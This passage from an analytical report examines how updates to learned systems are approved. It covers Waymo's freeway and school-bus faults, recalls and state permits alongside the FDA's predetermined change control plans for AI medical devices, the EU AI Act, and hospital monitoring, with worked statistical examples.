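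| By mid-November | Austin also has freeway service | Five markets |
| 11 November | California's motor vehicle department (DMV) restricts Waymo's permits | Stops in California, and Waymo then pauses it elsewhere |

Waymo's Phoenix cars had ignored signs for planned closures, and its April measures improved the cars' awareness of freeway closures and their response to them. In May the cars drove between cones that marked off a lane, because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. NHTSA's published recall report gives no end date for the April restrictions and doesn't make clear whether they covered the Bay Area. If they did, Waymo lifted them after addressing one way its cars could enter a construction zone, and the cars then entered one in a different way.

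The June software was a broader repair that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. Gizmodo reported that in July the company announced it was resuming freeway driving across its whole service area, "including areas with construction". On 29 July, the public could again take freeway rides in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). By November, Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) listed Austin among the freeway markets, so the service had grown larger than it was before the pause.

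Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Separately, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited repeated incursions despite corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo responded that there were no injuries or collisions in the Highway 101 incident.

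Part of this looks like a ratchet, since Waymo gave the June repair as its reason for returning to freeways with construction, and more failures followed. But the November failures happened in the Bay Area, where public freeway service had started a year earlier, and not in newly added Austin. They are therefore better evidence that the repair was incomplete than that a repaired car failed in harder conditions. The June software may still have made a difference. Checking this would require comparing incursions per construction zone passed before and after the update, and the news reports give only the incursions.

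The freeway envelope also shrank three times in eight months. In the spring Waymo narrowed it and later decided for itself when to widen it again. In November the state narrowed it, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the issues. The DMV's order covers both the deployment and driverless testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo therefore can't use driverless tests on California freeways to show that a new repair works there. It will have to rely on simulation, closed tracks, cars with a human driver, or evidence from other states. The ban makes people on those freeways safer in the meantime, but it may slow Waymo in gathering the evidence needed to lift it.

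### How California approves a wider envelope

A company that wants to carry paying passengers in driverless cars in California needs permission from two bodies. The DMV approves the operating envelope, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service.

On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo. Until then, the company could operate in northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, and in southern California mainly within Los Angeles. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* describes the new area as the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of southern California down to the Mexican border. The amendment also let Waymo deploy a new vehicle, the Ojai, in both the old and new areas.

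Waymo could not start charging for rides in the new area straight away because the change affected its Passenger Safety Plan. It first had to send the commission an updated plan, which it did on 28 January 2026. Anybody could file a protest within 20 days. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the commission's staff approved the plan on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's decision. The updates that Waymo highlighted include a way for riders to move their pickup point, a button that honks the horn, and replacement rides after an interrupted trip. These matter to passengers, but they don't test how a retrained model drives in Sacramento, which is for the DMV to assess.

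The envelope the DMV approved was already wide in every respect except geography. It includes all road types (freeways among them), all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation only when snow or ice is widespread on the road. According to Waymo, these terms had not changed since the DMV approved them in March 2025. The state had therefore approved freeways eight months before the public could ride on them. Its approval for "all rain" was still in effect when Waymo stopped its cars for the rain in November 2026.

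In practice, Waymo works within a smaller envelope than the state has approved. In its filing, the company reserves the right to adjust the limits for some or all cars by time of day, road feature or weather. This flexibility is useful, because it would be more dangerous if the company had to ask permission before pausing for a storm. But it also lets Waymo widen the limits again without new state approval, as long as it stays inside the permit. Most of the changes that matter for safety can happen well within the state's outer limit. The approved description doesn't specify the number of cars, so under its terms Waymo could also multiply its fleet without changing that limit.

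California's newer rules are more explicit about some changes. A California DMV draft defines a separate application for amending a permit's operating parameters. For heavy driverless trucks, state rules adopted in April 2026 require up to 500,000 miles of testing and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). By the rule of three, half a million miles without a given failure would show, with 95% confidence, that it happens less than about once in 167,000 miles. That would be useful evidence about construction-zone incursions if the route contained enough construction zones, but it would provide almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

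### Whether a repair can justify wider limits

Approving a repair means deciding that the new version should replace the old one in conditions where the old one already works. Widening the envelope is a further decision, to use the new version in conditions where neither version has a record. Evidence for the repair can support both decisions only if the tests included the wider conditions. If the robot company had tested the new version thoroughly in heavy rain, one committee could reasonably have approved both at the same meeting.

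A company should record the repair to its robots' kerb detection and the permission to operate in heavy rain as two decisions, because it may need to reverse only one. If the robots fall too often in heavy rain, the company can restrict them to light rain again and keep the better kerb detection. If it approved both as a single "rain update", it may be tempted to defend the heavy-rain trips because the repair was good.

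Returning to old limits after a repair is a harder case because it doesn't look like an expansion. The failure showed that whoever approved those limits had misjudged the system, so the earlier approval deserves less weight than it did, even though the fault that took the cars off the road now has a remedy. Waymo's weeks of driving in San Antonio without customers were therefore a sensible precaution, though they could test the flood repair only if it rained hard enough.

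The best argument against keeping the decisions apart is that it can leave a company stuck. Its robots may be capable in heavy rain, but the company can't collect records from heavy rain while it keeps the robots indoors. Simulation helps, but the company still has to find out whether the simulated water behaves like real water.

The envelope can grow in steps sized to the evidence. If a new version has met $n$ wet kerbs without a fall, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Even at that rate, another $n/3$ kerbs would bring about one fall on average. After 30,000 wet kerbs without a fall, an approver who will accept one expected fall could allow 10,000 more before reviewing the results again. This also limits volume, because the allowance counts encounters across the whole fleet, and a company that quadrupled its fleet would reach the next review sooner.

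The count of clean encounters has to start again at zero in heavy rain, unless the company can show that the rain barely changes how kerbs look to the camera. At zero, the rule does not allow unattended robots, so an employee would have to walk beside the robot for the first few hundred encounters, ready to catch it.

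## How medical device regulators approve changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device needs the FDA's permission to sell it, and normally needs permission again before making a significant change. Most moderate-risk devices go through a 510(k), a submission that compares the device with a similar one already on the market. The maker has to file another 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or greatly alters the device's intended use. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, and their makers have to file a supplement for almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness. For minor changes, makers mostly have to keep records.

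Retraining a diagnostic model is meant to change its performance, so a retrained version will often count as a significant change. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, acknowledged in a draft (IMDRF, 2025) that traditional review can delay important software updates. Makers therefore have a reason to retrain rarely and combine their changes into one submission. By June 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for monitoring medical AI, describes the models in marketed devices as generally locked.

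### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA approves changes in advance through predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which it authorizes together with the device. It first proposed them in a discussion paper in April 2019. The agency accepted some of these plans before it had explicit legal authority to do so, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Congress granted that authority in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a change that follows an authorized PCCP needs no new 510(k) or supplement.

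The FDA issued draft guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI devices in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024. It reissued the final guidance in August 2025 with the same main parts, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). That version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is still current. The guidance is not binding, although the law behind it is. Makers don't have to use a PCCP and can keep filing a submission for each change.

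Two documents published in August 2026 address related matters without changing the US rules. The regulators' forum, IMDRF, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) to help other countries adopt such plans. A discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026) asked for views on how to assess them before release and monitor them afterwards. It had drawn more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

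### What a plan contains

The first part of a PCCP is the description of modifications. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that it list a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. A maker might plan to retrain the model on more data of the same kind, to accept images from a new type of scanner, or to improve results for a particular group of patients. The maker also has to state how often it expects to update the device.

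A PCCP can't change the device's intended use. It generally shouldn't change the indications for use either, which name the conditions and patients the device is for, although the FDA allows a few exceptions, such as adding a compatible device. The FDA therefore treats fixing a device differently from widening the conditions it can be used in. If the delivery robots came under these rules, their maker could include retraining the kerb detector in a PCCP, but it would need a new submission to operate the robots in heavy rain.

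The second part, the modification protocol, covers four subjects:

- **Data.** The maker explains how it will collect new cases, who will determine the right answer for each, and how it will keep test cases away from the developers. Test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. If the maker wants to reuse a test set, the FDA asks how it will stop developers from learning too much from earlier results.
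- **Retraining.** The maker lists which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drop in performance.
- **Performance tests.** The maker fixes the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks in advance.
- **Update procedure.** The maker describes how the new version will reach users, what it will tell them, and how it will monitor the device afterwards. The FDA suggests saying whether users can decline an update and whether there is a plan for rollback, but does not insist on either.

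The tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, which limits bio-creep. But a device that improved a lot and then slowly declined could still pass both comparisons. Testing against every approved version, as in Feng, Emerson and Simon's strict rule, would catch the decline.

The third part is the impact assessment. The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. For example, an alarm might still work well if the maker retrains it to reduce false alarms or switches to a cheaper sensor, but miss patients who need help if the maker does both.

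### A patient monitor under a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor whose software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device. The FDA's example gives no numbers, but if the original caught 90% of episodes and the margin were three percentage points, the maker would have to show with 95% confidence that the new version catches more than 87%.

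Say the new version raises far fewer false alarms and catches 890 of 1,000 test episodes. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is

$$0.89 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{1000}} = 0.89 \pm 0.019.$$

The lower end is 87.1%, so the version passes. The maker updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the version without asking the FDA.

The maker then notices that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to add this to the device's indications for use. The new claim falls outside the plan, which contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission. The plan could still cover the same weights for detecting instability.

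Suppose the next candidate catches 267 of 300 test episodes. That is 89% again, but the smaller number of cases lowers the bottom of the interval to 85.5%, so the candidate fails. The maker has to record the failure and keep this version out of use. It can't widen the margin afterwards unless the FDA authorizes a revised plan.

However, the maker may repeat a test if it investigates the failure and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. A corrupted data file would presumably qualify. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that only an "unresolvable failure" blocks a release. Since the maker investigates its own failures, a company in a hurry has an incentive to find the failure resolvable. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 87% would pass a single test by luck about 2.5% of the time, but would have a 7% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

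A listed change also falls outside the plan if the maker doesn't follow the agreed method. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one in its protocol. The company needs a new submission, even if the new standard is better. Otherwise, a maker could look at the data first and then choose a standard that made its model look better. If a company releases such a change without a new submission, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seek a seizure or an injunction.

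### Who makes each decision

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which future changes may go in the plan | The maker proposes them, and FDA reviewers accept or reject them |
| Whether a particular change fits the plan | The maker, which can ask the FDA for advice |
| Whether the new version passed | The maker, using criteria that the FDA authorized |
| Whether to repeat a failed test | The maker, after investigating the cause |
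| When to install the new version | The maker or the hospital, depending on the plan |
| Whether to change the plan | The FDA, generally through a new submission |

In *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of an FDA webinar for manufacturers, the policy analyst Ayobami Adebowale explained that the agency may still authorize a device if its maker withdraws a plan for future changes that has unresolved problems. This makes it easier for reviewers to refuse a vague plan, because doing so doesn't keep the device from patients.

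US quality rules require makers to review and approve changes to a device's design, so someone at the company normally approves a new version even when the FDA doesn't look at it. Automatic updates are harder to fit into this system. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software installs changes without human review, but it advises makers to discuss them with the agency first and to limit how far the updates can go. For example, the patient monitor might make small adjustments to its alarm threshold by itself but need an engineer's approval for larger ones. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a PCCP is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

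A plan can also cover updates that differ between hospitals. The maker must explain which local conditions justify a difference, and the labelling should describe the version in use at each site. In the ventilator example, the plan allows the maker to tune the software for a group of patients at particular sites.

Getting enough local evidence is difficult. If a hospital has 50 test episodes and its version of the patient monitor catches 45 of them, the confidence interval is about eight points either way, which is far too wide to test a margin of three points. The maker could pool results from many hospitals, but this would measure the average performance of the local versions, and one bad version could go unnoticed.

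### How makers have used the plans

Few makers have a PCCP. Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized between 2023 and 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had one. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports how much they could find out about those 43 plans:

| Element of the plan | Share of plans that reported it |
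|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the maker will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The researchers worked from FDA databases, so a missing element may still be in the confidential file that the reviewers saw. Outsiders still can't check whether a change followed a protocol they can't see. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, but lets makers leave out trade secrets.

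The study counted plans but not the updates makers have carried out under them. One published update is to Fibresolve, software from IMVARIA that analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorized it in 2024. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses version 1 when that information is missing. The maker had specified both the new inputs and the new model architecture in advance.

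Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients:

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The versions disagreed about ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 corrected eight mistakes and made two new ones. These gains are small enough to be due to chance. The plan required version 2 to meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, and to score no more than ten points below version 1 on either measure. Ten points is a generous margin for sensitivity, since a drop from 41% to 31% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients that version 1 caught. Version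 2 did much better than required, with a confidence interval that ruled out a loss of more than about 1.2 points.

This is decent evidence that a plan can work for a modest change. But the evaluation reused the test set that had supported version 1's authorization, and results on that set will become less reliable if IMVARIA keeps using it. IMVARIA also took part in the evaluation. More importantly, the company trained the new model on patients from the same development data as version 1, not on failures from the field. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases in patients whose lungs still worked well, so the update did not improve detection of the cases the software was most likely to miss.

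### The European Union and other regulators

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements, and must pass another after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the maker did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the maker set them out in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

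This resembles a PCCP, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes. The Act also doesn't replace the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of "substantial modification." Under that regulation, makers manage changes mainly through their quality systems and notified bodies, the organizations that assess products under EU law. A maker could therefore plan a change well enough to avoid a new assessment under the AI Act and still need its notified body to review it under device law.

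The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. Until then, device makers have to follow the device rules and prepare for an exception that nobody has used.

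Britain and Canada are closer to the American approach. In 2023 their regulators and the FDA published joint principles requiring planned changes in PCCPs to be clearly defined and verifiable. A company can follow the same principles in all three countries, but each regulator decides separately. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that Australia's regulator has issued draft guidance, and that the international document assumes a device's intended use will stay the same throughout its planned changes.

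### Too narrow to help, or too broad to check

The law firm Ropes & Gray says a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) may not save time, because makers have to do a lot of work in advance without knowing how many changes, or what kinds, the FDA will accept. It also worries that FDA reviewers could privately give different companies different advice. There is little public evidence on whether the plans save time, and Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that it is hard to see whether they are delivering the efficiencies makers wanted.

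A plan lists changes in advance, but many field failures are unexpected. If the patient monitor misses episodes in elderly patients because it saw too few of them in training, the maker can probably fix it under a plan to retrain on more data. But if the monitor misses them because its signals don't contain the necessary information, the maker may need to add an input that nobody thought to list. Fixes for the failures its designers understood least would then still have to wait for a full review.

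Authorizing broader plans would be a risky way to solve this. A plan to "retrain whenever performance drops" would cover nearly anything, and an FDA reviewer could not assess changes that nobody had specified yet. Under the FDA's approach, a maker with more comprehensive tests can potentially include more changes. This is sensible as long as the tests cover more than the expected repairs. Surprising failures will still take longer, but an outside reviewer is most likely to spot something the maker overlooked in those cases.

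The low number of plans is weak evidence that the plans are too narrow, because some makers may never have meant to retrain their models and others may prefer to let someone else try the process first. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity but attribute it to barriers that nobody has yet identified. The surgeons' white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* warns that without good plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay useful improvements.

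### A maker that judges its own tests

Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the device maker that wants to release an update also decides whether the update passed its tests. Makers usually run their own tests for an ordinary 510(k) too, but an outside reviewer reads those results before patients are exposed to the new version. With a PCCP, the reviewer instead sets the pass mark before either side knows the results, which makes it harder for the maker to choose a convenient test.

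Makers have to keep the evidence they would otherwise have submitted, so an inspector can ask for it later. But if a maker files a new submission for some other change, the FDA wants only a summary of the updates already made under the plan and does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. A poor test might therefore go without outside review for years. The law does prevent competitors from using an unreviewed update as an easier benchmark, because a company that compares its new device with one that has a PCCP must use the version from before any changes under the plan.

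Setting the test in advance doesn't help if the test is wrong. The patient monitor's plan rewards a lower false-alarm rate, but an alarm that leads to successful treatment can look false in the records. The FDA asks makers about bias in new data, but its suggested questions don't cover whether the device changed the outcomes. It could add that question. For higher-risk devices, it could also require an independent body to hold the test cases and report only whether a version passed. This would cost money and slow each update, but still be quicker than a full submission.

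### The hospital's part

A hospital may have bought the patient monitor because of a trial of version 1, but after three updates its nurses are using software the trial did not test. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns that evidence for one version does not automatically support a modified one, and argues that this makes version control an ethical as well as a technical matter for hospital departments.

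The FDA recommends that labelling state that a device has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and describe the changes made so far and the device's current performance. A new version also needs a new device identifier if the device has to carry one. This information may not reach the people at the bedside, since a nurse on a night shift is unlikely to reread the instructions. Eglovitch reports that, among the PCCPs Dabek and colleagues studied that included a notification plan, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions for use, and only 33% on a message in the device's interface. Showing the version number beside each result would be more useful, and the FDA asks makers how they will present it.

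A hospital could act as a second approval gate by testing each update before using it. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends that monitoring plans name the people responsible and set thresholds for action, including rollback. It also recommends documenting the model version and every material update. That is a lot to ask of a small hospital. With only 50 cases, it could discover that an update doesn't work with its scanner, but it couldn't detect a three-point drop in sensitivity.

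Local monitoring matters partly because it may be the only way to detect a gradual decline in performance. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse event database can't capture such a decline because it is not a reportable event. If hospitals recorded which version of the system produced each result and shared their counts with the maker, they could detect a decline that none of them could detect alone.

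If hospitals can refuse an update, the maker may have to support both version 2 and version 4, and patients at hospitals that stay on version 2 will go without any repairs in the newer one. A staged rollout would be easier to manage. A few large hospitals with enough patients could try the update first, and the others could install it after seeing the results. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends a similar approach for devices that reach patients early, in which the maker sets rules, before the rollout begins, for stopping or reversing it.

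## How updates to automated vehicles are approved

A company that runs driverless cars in the United States mostly approves its own updates. It picks the tests, judges the results and installs the new version without having to agree the tests with a federal agency first. The federal regulator usually gets involved only after something has gone wrong on the road. The maker of a patient monitor, by contrast, has to agree its tests with the FDA before it can update the device without a new submission.

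### Twelve criteria and no published pass marks

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to a release candidate. The criteria fall roughly into three groups:

| Group | Criteria | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| How the car is likely to drive | Collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, impeded progress, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, high-severity situations | Does it drive well enough, compared with people or with a fixed target? |
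| How sound the engineering is | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation | Have engineers found the hazards and tested the safeguards? |
| How the company handles problems | Severity estimates for bugs, risk management, field safety | Has somebody dealt with each known problem, and is anyone watching for new ones? |

In the collision avoidance tests, another road user creates the danger, for example by pulling out in front of the car. Waymo compares the candidate's result with that of a modeled driver who is sober and looking at the danger. It grades scenarios in groups, so a candidate can do worse than the modeled driver in one scenario if it does better in others in the same group.

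To assess predicted collision risk, Waymo combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of how they could have turned out. It estimates collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares these rates with those of human drivers and its own earlier releases. The comparison with earlier releases tests only for regressions that lead to collisions, so Waymo needs another criterion to detect when a new version breaks a traffic law without hitting anything.

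Two of the criteria can conflict. A car that stops improperly or delays the traffic behind it scores badly on impeded progress, and one that moves when it should have waited scores badly on traffic rules. This conflict appeared in the school-bus fault of 2025, when a feature meant to keep cars out of the way overrode the duty to stay stopped. Waymo has not published how that release scored on either criterion.

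The paper contains no numerical targets, so an outsider can learn what Waymo measures but not what result would stop a release. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure, and in one place they print a threshold as "X%".

Waymo also doesn't combine the twelve results into a single score. Favarò and colleagues think this isn't yet possible with so many kinds of risk, so people at Waymo weigh the results together. One failing measure seldom decides the outcome, although they report that single events have blocked a release or restricted a service already in operation. Weighing the results together makes sense for measures as different as cybersecurity and braking, but it also means that nobody could reconstruct a decision from the test results and targets alone.

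### Who decides at Waymo

Each criterion has an expert owner who runs the tests, writes a report on the candidate and presents it in person. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reads the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the decision.

The same people set the pass marks before each round of evaluation. The owners propose them, the committee turns them into guidance, and the Board approves or changes them. Waymo therefore commits to the test before it sees the results, as a device maker does under a PCCP, but it can revise its pass marks for the next round without outside approval.

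The Board doesn't only accept or reject a candidate. It also decides how Waymo may use it:

- **Operating envelope.** The Board can leave out a condition, such as denser fog, until it has more confidence in the software.
- **Rollout.** It sets how quickly the release spreads through the fleet and from city to city.
- **Mileage.** It caps the number of miles the fleet may drive.
- **Locations.** It divides those miles among cities, because "rain" may mean a drizzle in one and a downpour in another.

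The mileage cap works like the delivery robots' allowance in the earlier discussion of wet kerbs. Suppose the Board thinks a new release could cause a certain failure up to five times per million miles, and will accept no more than two such failures before it reviews the results again. It should then cap the release at 400,000 miles. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so it would have reached that cap in about a day and a half. In practice, a cap this tight would mean giving the release to a small part of the fleet.

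A separate team writes Waymo's safety case and examines whether the process works as intended. The team's leaders did not develop the tests, and another internal reviewer checks its work for bias. This is a safeguard against self-deception, but everyone involved works for Waymo.

Urgent repairs can follow a different process. Waymo's Field Safety programme monitors the cars in use and can suspend all or part of the service. In the school-bus case, its committee decided to release a repair outside the normal schedule. The Safety Board first appears in the company's published chronology a month later, when it decided on a recall. Waymo has not said whether the Board also reviewed the repair before its release, or how many of the twelve criteria the repair had to meet.

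### Recalls instead of permission

Under US law, a manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards before putting them on the road. These standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, so a car could meet all of them and still illegally pass a stopped school bus. NHTSA, the federal regulator, doesn't approve vehicles beforehand, and it doesn't normally approve software updates either.

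NHTSA's main powers apply after deployment. If a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must recall it. The regulator can investigate a suspected defect, demand documents and order a recall, though manufacturers usually file one first. A company that ignores the regulator's questions risks a court order and a fine. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, put the maximum fine at $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

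The word "recall" can be misleading when the product is software. Waymo owns all its cars, so it has no customers to notify or ask to bring a car in for repair. For Waymo, a recall is a formal record of a defect and its remedy, which the company can file after installing the remedy.

### Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), similar incidents had probably happened already, given how many miles the fleet drove.

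Austin's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A district without cameras might have had just as many illegal passes and not known about them.

Waymo began installing its repair on 5 November. The same day, it told the district in writing that software updates were in place. The last cars did not receive the update until 17 November.

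Austin ISD's lawyer replied three days later with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, and five of them had happened after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

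Some of the cars involved in the five violations may not yet have received the repair, so the violations don't prove that it had failed. The next violation is harder to explain this way because it happened on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the rollout. One of its cars passed a bus that was loading students. The bus had stood with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, a district representative said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The violation was the twentieth incident the district knew of, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

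### What the recall added

The Safety Board met the next day. It considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, among other information, and decided on a recall. Waymo announced the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December and filed the papers five days later.

The recall brought no new repair, since the remedy Waymo reported to NHTSA was the software it had finished installing in November. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, overlooks this when he counts the update and the recall as two failed fixes. His stronger objection, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, concerns the cause.

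Waymo said that, after the August release, stopped cars moved off to avoid blocking the bus. The repaired software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped. Waymo has not explained how it made this change. Engineers could have retrained a model, written a rule or changed how the software ranks the two goals. The release that contained the repair also made other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, so even a clear drop in violations would not show which change had worked.

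Koopman points out that the cause given in the recall report explains only cars that stop, or begin to stop, and then move off too soon. In many of the videos, he writes, the Waymo car never visibly stopped or even slowed down. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's buses, told School Transportation News that some cars did not stop before they reached the bus. If both are right, the fleet had at least two faults, and the repair may have fixed only the one described in the recall report.

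Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, while the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Part of the gap may arise because not every violation leads to a citation, but Waymo also counted only events that it attributed to this fault. A recall report that counts only those events can be accurate about the fault and still make the cars seem safer near children than they are.

### Seven buses in a car park

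In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the district's buses and a car park for tests. Waymo brought two cars, and he supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The tests lasted four hours, and the district's staff did whatever Waymo asked. Afterwards, Hafezizadeh said, there were "another two or three violations".

Waymo called the event a data collection and said it covered various light patterns and conditions. This suggests the company was also examining how well its cars recognise a bus's signals, which is a different problem from deciding how to respond to them. Flashing lights differ between makes of bus, so it was useful to have seven makes and models in one place.

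Four hours would have been far too short to test whether the cars were now safe. Koopman puts the Waymo fleet in Austin at about 200 cars. If each car met one stopped bus per school day, the fleet would meet 1,000 a week, and the district's 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 1.5 in 1,000. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 2,000 encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below that. Two cars in a car park could not have completed that many encounters in an afternoon, and even the full fleet would have needed two weeks of normal service. The quickest way to test the repair was therefore to expose schoolchildren to it, unless Waymo put a human driver in each car.

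### The wrong answer from Michigan

Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus coming the other way, with its stop arms out and students getting on. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the software from a distance. Another car went by before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

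This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate vehicles. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, despite the School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

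The assistant was plainly wrong, but other measures could have prevented the violation. The software had correctly stopped the car, then prompted the assistant to confirm whether what it had detected was real. The assistant may have had a poor view of the stop arms, or may have seen other cars driving past and drawn the wrong conclusion. Waymo could improve the camera view, reword the question, or forbid its cars to pass a bus with an extended stop arm whatever the assistant answers. None of these changes requires retraining the driving model, and testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

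In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what role remote assistants play around school buses, on what grounds they may let a car proceed, and how the company changes the screen they use. The answers were due on 20 January, eight days after the violation in Austin.

According to School Bus Fleet, a Waymo spokesperson told the television station KXAN that the company appreciated the NTSB's work and would remain "a committed and collaborative party to the investigation". Waymo was also testing further with the district's buses. It did not publicly dispute that its assistant had given the wrong answer.

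### Who declared the fault fixed

Waymo did, several times and in increasingly careful terms:

| Date | Waymo's statement | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Software updates are in place | Five violations in about two weeks, some perhaps by cars still waiting for the update |
| 5 December 2025 | The cars are now better than human drivers in these situations | 24 violations in total by mid-January, up from 20 |
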